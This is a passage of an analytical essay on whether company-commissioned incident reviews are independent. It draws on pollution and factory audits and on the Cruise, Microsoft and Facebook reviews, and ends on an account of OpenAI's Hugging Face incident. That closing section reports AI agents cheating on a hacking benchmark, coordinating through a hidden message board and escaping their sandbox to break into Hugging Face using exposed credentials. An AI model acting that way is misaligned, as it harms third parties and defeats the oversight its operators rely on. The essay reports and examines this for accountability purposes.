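Even when a company completes a recommendation and this reduces harm, it may have acted for reasons unrelated to the review. BSR noted that Meta was already making progress on many of its 21 recommendations. The Oversight Board was asking for some of the same changes, and Meta attributed its extra Hebrew moderation in 2023 to the war. Meta's updates do not help to separate these causes, because they describe its actions, presumably for legal reasons, as steps that "may correlate to points BSR raised".

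The civil rights audit offers some of the better evidence that an assessment caused a change. When it began, Facebook had no civil rights team and, by its own admission, nobody with civil rights expertise in its senior leadership. Meta later wrote that it had created the team "as a result of the audit", and NPR also reported that it hired Austin in response. Civil rights groups had been demanding something similar, so the audit may have worked mainly by bringing their pressure into the company. The change to housing advertisements is much weaker evidence of the audit's effect, because Facebook agreed to it in March 2019 to settle lawsuits.

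Companies could easily collect better evidence if they planned for it. A company could give the reviewer its existing plans and budgets on the first day, so that everyone could later see which actions were new. Internal records could show that managers had rejected an idea before reading the report and changed their minds afterward. To measure the effect on users, Meta could have introduced dialect routing for some Arabic posts before others, had independent Arabic speakers recheck a random sample from each group, and published the two error rates.

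## Does it matter who picks and pays the reviewer?

Facebook hired BSR to assess its conduct in Myanmar, then in Cambodia, and in 2021 in Israel and Palestine. Repeat business gives a consultancy an obvious reason not to upset its client. But BSR took a broader view of the company's responsibility in Israel and Palestine than it had in Myanmar, which would be surprising if repeat business had been softening its reports. The two cases differ in many other ways, though, and nobody knows what a reviewer with nothing at stake would have written about either. Researchers have come close to comparing reviewers with and without such a stake among pollution auditors, factory inspectors and accountants.

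### How an honest reviewer can end up lenient

Dependence on a company can bias a report without anyone lying. In the simplest case, a reviewer who wants another contract can choose the gentler term whenever two are defensible. Choices between terms such as "contributed" and "directly linked" determine much of a report's meaning.

Selection can have the same effect even if no reviewer softens a finding to please the client. Honest experts differ in how much evidence they want before they blame a company, and a company can read their earlier reports and hire one whose standards suit it. Microsoft, for example, knew Covington's work on AnyVision before it hired the firm again in 2025, though that does not show it was looking for leniency. If companies did choose this way, the reports as a group would be milder than the profession's general opinion, even though every reviewer was sincere and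 a search of their emails would find nothing improper.

Reviewers also need the company's permission to see internal evidence, so refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review, but it cannot examine internal evidence from the next incident unless the company involved gives it access.

Reviewers can also be biased without noticing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. People find it easier to think of arguments for the side they are already on. A reviewer who has spent weeks with a company's staff has also heard their reasons for every decision, perhaps in more detail than the complaints of the people harmed. If Moore and colleagues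 are right, a reviewer's sincere assurance that it felt no pressure is weak evidence that its judgment was unaffected.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A consultancy is finishing a review and could defend either a harsh report or a mild one. It thinks it has a 70% chance of getting another contract from the client, worth $400,000, after a mild report and a 20% chance after a harsh one. Its expected fees from that contract are $280,000 after a mild report and $80,000 after a harsh one, so a harsh report costs it $200,000 in expected fees.

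If the consultancy writes a mild report and journalists or a court later show that it missed something serious, it will lose $1 million of work from other clients who want a reviewer the public will believe. Whether a mild report is the better choice for the consultancy depends on how likely that is.

| Chance that outsiders expose the mild report | Expected loss of other work | Expected value of a mild report | Expected value of a harsh report |
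|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $230,000 | $80,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 40% | $400,000 | –$120,000 | $80,000 |

Below 20%, the mild report pays better. Above 20%, the damage to the consultancy's reputation outweighs the extra fees and the harsh report pays better. In general, a mild report pays when

A reviewer picked and paid by the company under review has an incentive to write a mild report when the expected gain from future work exceeds the expected loss from being exposed. The expected gain is the value of the next contract multiplied by how much a mild report, compared with a harsh one, raises the chance of being rehired. The expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by what the reviewer would lose if exposed.

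Secrecy encourages mild reports, because outsiders can hardly expose a report as too mild if they have never seen it. If the consultancy's other clients would also rather avoid a harsh reviewer, a harsh report might cost it, say, $100,000 of their business. A harsh report would then be more profitable than a mild one only if the chance of exposure exceeded 30%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

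In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists have tested what happens when auditors' incentives change. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and report to both the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

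The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, despite the scheme's safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

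Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to try something else. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for the audit. They divided the plants at random, left 240 under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233 during 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
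- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

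Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their figures for particles in boiler smoke were especially implausible. They reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of it. In the repeat checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Auditors seem to have written down passing numbers that were ordinary enough not to attract attention.

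Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued, however. Auditors still reported particle readings just under the limit at 39% of plants, while the repeat checks found such readings at 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system than at the plants that had hired them directly. So the same firm reported differently depending on its terms, and the reform did not work simply by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

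Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% cut. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The Board mostly reserved its worst penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so only those plants had much to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of it, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

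The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who picked the auditor or who paid. Every plant under the new system received all the changes at once, and the researchers had too few plants to test each change separately. They also expected some of the changes to do little alone. For example, a central fund would not stop plants from shopping around for a lenient auditor if they could still choose their own. There are some clues that checking accuracy and paying for it had effects of their own. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, and auditors at plants under the usual system became more accurate after a recent repeat check on one of their clients.

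The experiment lasted only two years and covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles. Over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's audits were also so poor initially that almost any serious reform had a lot of room to improve them.

### Factory audits and who paid

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. The brand, the factory or an intermediary pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out all of them.

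Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. These distortions are small compared with those in Gujarat, and the team's makeup mattered about as much as who paid. For example, teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams.

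Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with one another and allowed for the year, team size and whether the factory had advance notice. But nobody assigned the payer at random, and the payer was only a background variable in a study of other influences. Brands nearly always decided who would pay. Interviews suggested that this decision did not depend on how well a factory behaved, though the researchers could not rule out some hidden difference. They also had no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings, so they could not tell whether an auditor who listed fewer violations had missed some or had fewer to find.

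The researchers had data from only one auditing company, so they could not measure the effect of companies shopping for a lenient auditor. Their 8% figure may therefore understate the effect when the company under review both chooses and pays the reviewer.

### Accountants in the laboratory

Incident reviewers spend much of their time on questions that no instrument can settle. The closest experimental evidence on such questions comes from accountants. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five invented cases that the accounting rules did not clearly resolve. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outsider who might invest in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time,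 compared with 21% for those working for the potential investor.

The gap is modest, but the prompt was only a line in a questionnaire. The auditors had no real client, no fee at stake and nobody to justify their answers to. They were also on their guard, because the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. A real client might well have more influence. However, when the researchers asked the same auditors to work out the right figures themselves, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

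In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers to play buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictional company. Each agent privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it was close to a neutral expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the panel's.

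These private estimates did not differ significantly whether agents earned a flat fee, a share of the result or a chance of future business. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and agents favoured their own side even when they had never met the person they were working for. If the same is true of incident reviewers, one who refuses payment but thinks of the company as a client could still favour the company.

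The result on pay needs caution. Only about 19 agents worked under each set of terms, too few to detect a moderate effect, and pay did seem to change what agents told their clients. Of the agents hoping for future business, 17% endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and most of the changes those agents suggested moved it further in the client's favour. All the agents were also acting openly for one side, which an outside reviewer is not supposed to do.

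### Does reputation keep reviewers honest?

Much of a reviewer's value to clients comes from its reputation. Microsoft could have asked an obscure firm to investigate AnyVision, but people were more likely to believe an audit led by a former US attorney general. By this argument, a reviewer known for leniency would soon have nothing to offer clients, and companies with a good case would pay more for a strict one.

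Some of the best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, where *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that had hired them in the usual way. A few were about right, while the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. The accurate firms seem to have earned more. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients received about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers think that relatively clean plants hired accurate auditors to prove their cleanliness to the regulator. The regulator's head told them that it knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

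These estimates are rough because they come from only 17 firms, and the difference in fees was not statistically significant. Even at face value, they show that reputation supported a few good auditors in a market where false reports were routine. Credit rating agencies also have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues' article on the experiment cites a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

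Concern for its reputation gives a reviewer a reason to do good work only if the people whose opinion it values can judge that work. Microsoft never named the outside firm that did its May 2025 review, so the firm had little public reputation to lose when the Guardian's story came out. Laura Murphy had more to lose when she audited Facebook's civil rights record, because she was well known among the civil rights groups that had pressed for the audit and they could read her full reports.

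### From pollution readings to incident reviews

None of these researchers studied law firm inquiries, human rights assessments or investigations of AI incidents. A pollution reading has a right answer, and a second team can check it a few days later, but there is no similar way to check whether Facebook "contributed" to the violence in Myanmar.

This probably makes incident reviews less prone to fabrication than the Gujarat audits, but more prone to slanted judgement. An auditor in Gujarat had to make up a number to please a plant, whereas an incident reviewer can please a company by giving its explanation more space or treating a warning as ambiguous. Incident reviewers routinely face the kind of ambiguous cases that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman chose on purpose.

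Incident reviewers may have less room to be lenient than the auditors in Gujarat. Campaigners and journalists read published assessments closely, as they did BSR's on Myanmar, whereas the Board in Gujarat barely looked at the audits it received. A company may also have only one serious incident, so the reviewer has less reason to count on being hired for another. But there are few large technology companies, and they hire the same firms for different jobs. Meta and Microsoft both used Foley Hoag, for instance, and a law firm may earn far more from a client's ordinary legal work than from a single inquiry.

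We can reasonably expect incident reviews to be biased in the same direction, but not by the same amount, so the 80% from Gujarat and the 8% from the factory audits shouldn't be applied to a report on an AI company. Readers have reason to doubt findings that rest on judgement and favour the client more than the rest of a report, and to put more trust in findings that hurt the client, because the reviewer had reasons to avoid them.

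Others can check some parts of an incident review. For example, reviewers who sort thousands of posts or agent transcripts into categories could ask people the company did not choose to sort a random sample, then publish how often the two groups agreed.

### Changing who picks and who pays

Gujarat adopted much of the experiment's design in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so plants, auditors and regulators have no say in the choice, and plants still pay for the audits at a fixed cost, according to J-PAL. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random selection and bar auditors from projects on which they have previously consulted, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules leave payment to any guidelines the central government may issue, according to Mongabay India's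 *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

Having an outside body assign the reviewer is harder for incident reviews because fewer people can do the work. But the body could keep a list of qualified reviewers and choose from it, even if the list had only four names. In 2021 the Oversight Board recommended an independent examination of how Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew, and Meta then picked BSR itself. If the Board had named the reviewer, Meta could still have paid for the work and supplied the data, but it could not have chosen a reviewer for being lenient.

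Under pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund before anything went wrong, perhaps in proportion to their size. The fund would then pay the reviewer, so the company under review would not pay for its own report directly. This would achieve little if that company still chose the reviewer. If the contributing companies controlled the fund, they might also favour reviewers whom none of them feared.

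A cooling-off period would bar the reviewer from other work for the company for some years before and after the review. In the invented example, banning the next contract removes the $200,000 reward for mildness, so even a small chance of exposure makes the harsh report more profitable for the reviewer. But if other companies would withdraw $100,000 of business from a harsh reviewer, the mild report is still more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. The ban also excludes people who already know the company's systems, and that knowledge can matter a great deal in the first days after a hack.

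Rotating auditors is a weaker version of the same idea. Short and colleagues recommend regularly changing the individuals who audit a factory, and they note that California makes companies change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas reports every six years. Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same firm did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because a plant could replace one lenient firm with another.

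Disclosing past contracts is the easiest remedy, and companies could start at once, but according to Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, disclosure is often ineffective and can make matters worse. Cain devoted a doctoral dissertation to its shortcomings. One difficulty is that readers do not know how much to discount a conflicted reviewer's findings. Learning that BSR had worked for Facebook before would not tell them how far to adjust the words "directly linked".

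Disclosure would be more useful if it helped outsiders see how the company chose the reviewer. The company could publish its other contracts with the reviewer over the past five years, the names of the other candidates it considered, and whether any declined because of the terms.

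## Do the findings hold up when others investigate?

Nobody can rerun an incident the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat could remeasure a plant's chimney, but a public body sometimes investigates an incident that a company has already had reviewed. The UN mission and BSR, for example, both examined Facebook's role in Myanmar. A fuller comparison is possible for Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise published its lawyers' report in January 2024, and by that November three government bodies had penalised the company over the same conduct.

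### What a second investigation can test

A public body usually sets its own questions, and it may be able to interview people who would not talk to the company's reviewers. If it finds the same facts, they deserve more trust. If it disagrees, the reason matters, because it may have seen evidence the reviewers missed, asked a different question, or read the same documents less charitably.

Official findings have weaknesses too. When agencies settle cases, the published facts are partly negotiated, and an agency that feels misled has its own interest in how the events are described. Some officials also start from the company's report, so their agreement with it proves little.

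Comparing commissioned reviews with official investigations of the same incidents can't show how often the reviews are wrong, because officials tend to investigate the worst cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of every 100 reviews reach a seriously wrong conclusion. Officials reopen eight of those 10 because something looks off, and eight of the 90 sound ones. Half of the reopened reviews would then be wrong, five times the rate among all reviews.

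### The Cruise crash and its reviewers

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She was seriously injured, and Cruise paid her $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024).

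Cruise briefed several agencies the next day. On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. The DMV complained that Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging and had not mentioned that the car moved again. A day later Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. It also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to work out why the car had moved. Cruise paid the lawyers, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024), and their clients included two GM companies.

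Cruise (2024) released the 105-page report on January 25 and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Its pages still carried a notice of legal privilege. The release was less voluntary than it looks, because a CPUC judge had already ordered Cruise to submit the report by January 30.

Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access to staff and files, and the firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But they treated the job as an internal review and interviewed no regulators. They relied mainly on the memories and messages of Cruise's own people to establish what was said in disputed conversations.

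The lawyers also lost witnesses because of their client's decisions. On December 14, while they were still investigating, Cruise announced that it was laying off 24% of its staff. The lawyers learned only afterward about two remote operators in Arizona, whose accounts a Cruise employee had written down in October. According to those notes, one operator said "you could see and hear the bumps" and the other saw the car already pulling over. One declined an interview and the other never replied. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen that evening.

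### What the lawyers concluded

Much of the report is damning. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Six of them met that morning to prepare for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to notes from the meeting, a deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly".

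Yet nobody from Cruise raised it with NHTSA, the DMV or the mayor's office. The company planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The presenter's home internet connection kept failing, and at the NHTSA meeting he stopped the video after the impact to take questions and did not resume it. One employee told the lawyers that a colleague left the DMV meeting saying "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

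Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But on the most serious question, it found that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Its reasons were that employees had tried to play the full video for them, had sent it to NHTSA the same day and had offered it to the CPUC. It added that employees had played the video without trouble for San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, who might well have told the DMV.

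The last two of those reasons are weaker than the first two. In a sworn declaration filed by the CPUC (2023), a CPUC analyst said that Cruise's representative neither showed nor offered her any video. She also recalled him telling her that the car stopped immediately after the collision. Quinn Emanuel leaned towards the representative's account because internal messages supported it. One of these was written on October 10, before the DMV had accused Cruise of anything, so it does support his account, but it was written by a colleague of his. Later in the report, the lawyers still cited the disputed offer as evidence of good faith.

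By the report's own account, the employees who argued for showing the city agencies the full video had not yet watched it and did not know it showed the dragging, so their argument cannot show that they wanted to disclose it. The presenter did know. Cruise answered truthfully when a city official asked if the car had moved with the woman underneath, but again nobody volunteered that information.

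Whether the DMV saw the full video remains unsettled. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered which version the DMV saw said it was the full one, but one agreed with the DMV that it was not. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought the DMV had more likely seen the full version, but accepted that officials may well have been unable to see the dragging. It considered the debate beside the point because Cruise should have told them about the dragging.

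### The written reports, and what Cruise admitted

NHTSA requires a company to report such a crash within a day and to file updates after 10 and 30 days, describing what happened before, during and after it. Cruise's first two written reports left out the dragging, and connection problems cannot explain that omission.

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. The people he sent it to for approval included two lawyers who did know. One was the deputy general counsel from the morning's preparation meeting. The other had attended the NHTSA briefing and wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Somebody changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. The paralegal filed the second report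 without any lawyer checking it. Only the third report, which Cruise revised at GM's urging, described the car "pulling the individual forward".

Quinn Emanuel established all of this. It also rejected some employees' argument that the rules required an account of only the collision. But it attributed the omissions to misunderstanding and weak oversight.

Federal prosecutors charged the same omission as a crime. In November 2024 Cruise signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it while the company meets their conditions. Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The company agreed to pay $500,000, set up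 a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year of the three-year agreement.

The two accounts agree on nearly all the published facts, including that the video failed to play, but disagree on intent. Even that disagreement is partial, because "influence" covers more than outright deception, and Quinn Emanuel had written only that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not prove an intent to mislead. A company may also admit a charge because a trial would cost more. No court tested the evidence, and the prosecutors' announcement included no message or testimony that the lawyers had lacked. Still, ten months later Cruise itself could not maintain the finding that was most helpful to it. Quinn Emanuel had based that finding largely on what employees did with the video, while the charge concerned a document.

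Prosecutors counted Cruise's internal investigation in its favour, including its decision to publish the findings and share some privileged documents. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* connected this to the relatively light punishment. A company therefore has a financial reason to commission a thorough review, even an embarrassing one. The FBI and the transport department's inspector general ran the criminal investigation, but Cruise supplied presentations, documents and witnesses, so prosecutors did not work entirely independently of the company's reviewers.

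### What NHTSA and the CPUC added

NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise on September 30 (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*), six weeks before the prosecutors penalised the company.

 

The consent order, in which a company accepts an agency's terms without a trial, also went beyond the crash that Quinn Emanuel had examined. NHTSA announced that Cruise had amended four other crash reports to add missing detail, so incomplete reporting was evidently not limited to one crash. The lawyers' scope had given them no reason to check for this. The order runs for at least two years and requires Cruise to plan better reporting, meet with NHTSA quarterly and provide data on miles driven, software updates and traffic violations. NHTSA discovered the original omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise, well before any reviewer corrected the company's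 written account.

The CPUC's case is a much weaker test of the lawyers' work. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle it, then raised the offer to the legal maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). San Francisco's transport agency objected, arguing in its *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC’s Offer* (2024) that the two commissioned reports were neither accurate nor complete and that no settlement should rest on them alone. It also objected to the lawyers' use of the city's meeting with Cruise as proof of good faith.

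The agency gave little detail about the errors it had in mind, and it was hardly neutral, since Cruise executives regarded it as a frequent opponent. But it asked only that the CPUC gather more information or hold its originally planned hearing. At a hearing in February 2024, the judge, Robert Mason, questioned a Quinn Emanuel lawyer and doubted that litigation would drag on, according to Local News Matters. In June he approved the settlement, partly to spare staff what he called "potentially protracted litigation". SFist reported that the CPUC had declined to investigate for itself and relied on the report Cruise had paid for. The CPUC's penalty therefore does not corroborate the lawyers' findings or resolve the disagreement between the analyst and Cruise's representative.

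### Why the car moved

Exponent's engineers inspected the car, studied its recorded data and met Cruise's staff. They found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side one, because the sensors detected only the woman's raised leg just before impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side collision and make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but because its map mislabelled a lane edge, it kept driving in search of a place to stop.

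Exponent thought that probably neither the car nor a human driver would have avoided hitting the woman. It added that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on, so in this respect the car fell short of the company's promise of cars that are "better than human".

Cruise had given the same main cause in November 2023, when it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. This is weak corroboration, because Exponent relied on Cruise's data and had read Cruise's own analysis. Neither commissioned report addressed whether the cars were safe in general. NHTSA had opened a wider evaluation covering four encounters with pedestrians, but closed it, citing the recall. *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis*, in Transport Topics, noted that the agency took no action and that GM had decided weeks earlier to shut down the business.

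Cruise may also be an unusually favourable example of a commissioned review. Luu, commenting on the report, argues that the report's length and depth reflect the culture of safety-critical industries, and that the behaviour it condemns is normal in technology companies. Cruise could not carry passengers without permits, so it needed a report that regulators would take seriously. A company that does not have to win back a permit has less reason to pay for such a report.

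### Microsoft and the missing crash dump

Microsoft's own investigators produced its explanation of a 2023 break-in, so the explanation's failure does not count against commissioned reviews. But it shows what can happen when nobody outside the company can ask for the proof.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the Exchange Online email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was made for consumer accounts, but a flaw allowed it to work on government ones too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

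That September, Microsoft published what it considered the most probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. A system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump, which included the key by mistake. Staff had moved the dump to a less protected network, where the hackers probably reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft.

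The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and industry experts that could not compel evidence, examined the same intrusion and released its report in April 2024. It found that Microsoft had never located a crash dump containing the key and still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

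The Board agreed with Microsoft about the stolen key and the flaw that made it useful to the intruders. It disagreed about how much was known about the theft, and it asked the broader question of why the key still worked. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage in 2021, though it had no automatic system to replace them. The Board also questioned rival cloud companies and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for the failings when he testified to Congress that June.

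A reviewer hired by Microsoft could have checked whether the crash dump existed, if the terms of the review allowed it. Comparing Microsoft with its competitors would have been harder, because they had little reason to show their security practices to a rival's consultant.

### PwC and Facebook's privacy programme

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook under an arrangement with more official backing. In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The final order, issued in 2012, required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, and the FTC had to approve the choice. The assessments were routine rather than responses to an incident, but one of the biggest privacy scandals in the company's history happened while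 they were under way.

An app on Facebook gathered data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never installed it, and its developer passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook knew of this by December 2015, when the Guardian reported it. PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017, a period that includes the Guardian's report, and concluded that they were operating with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. A redacted copy of the assessment became public in 2018, after the scandal broke, but it did not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the affair.

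In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, alleging among other things that it had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme for the outside apps that used its data. That allegation is hard to reconcile with PwC's opinion. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting the allegations. PwC may have tested the listed controls competently and still missed the problem, because an assessor can confirm that a control works as management describes it without asking whether it is the right control.

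The FTC's new terms suggest that it saw this weakness. The 2019 order requires assessors to gather facts and run tests themselves, and forbids them to rely primarily on what management tells them. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor it has approved. Facebook must also tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has compromised the data of 500 or more users, so a future assessor should not have to learn about another Cambridge Analytica from a newspaper.

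The new terms may have produced tougher reviews. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor working under them had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme serious enough to put the public at risk. But Facebook also had a different assessor and stricter requirements by then, so the change in terms is only one possible explanation. The FTC was also citing the assessment in a new case against the company, which Meta contested.

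### The pairs side by side

The powers listed are those of the company-side reviewers. The last column separates what companies admitted from what officials alleged or found.

| Reviewer | Powers | Evidence | Finding | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn Emanuel, for Cruise | Full access to staff and files by consent, but no way to compel former workers | Over 205,000 documents and 88 interviewees, no regulators | Cruise failed to disclose the dragging, but the evidence did not establish intent to mislead | Cruise admitted a false report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation; it also amended four other crash reports |
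| Exponent, for Cruise | Access by consent | The car, its data and Cruise's engineers | The software mistook a frontal collision for a side one | NHTSA closed its wider evaluation with reference to the recall |
| Microsoft's own staff, on Exchange Online | Control of the company's systems and records | Internal records, with no logs of the theft | The key probably escaped in a crash dump | The Board found that Microsoft had located no such dump and did not know how the hackers got the key |
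| PwC, for Facebook under an FTC order | Access through Facebook, under an order that allowed reliance on management's statements | Tests of the privacy controls Facebook described | The controls were sufficiently effective | The FTC alleged that the programme was inadequate; Facebook paid $5 billion without admitting it |

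## What did outsiders learn about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident?

The Hugging Face incident also has two published accounts, neither written by a regulator. On August 26, 2026, METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page report, and OpenAI released its own 37-page report. The outside researchers depended on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence, so their agreement with the company counts for less than a regulator's would. But they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and the two accounts differ on some important points.

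### The incident

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet.

Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, some of them began leaving messages for one another on one of OpenAI's internal systems. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Agents reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and broke into parts of the company's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories and some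 other private data.

Much of this effort was unnecessary. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, a check that OpenAI was not running.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on July 21. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. METR published its proposal for investigating such incidents on July 28. The next day, METR and Redwood agreed to much narrower terms with OpenAI.

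### What the researchers could examine

Three researchers did the work over six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They used the credits to analyse OpenAI's own data, so the credits were a weaker inducement than a fee, but the researchers could not have done the work without them.

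The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

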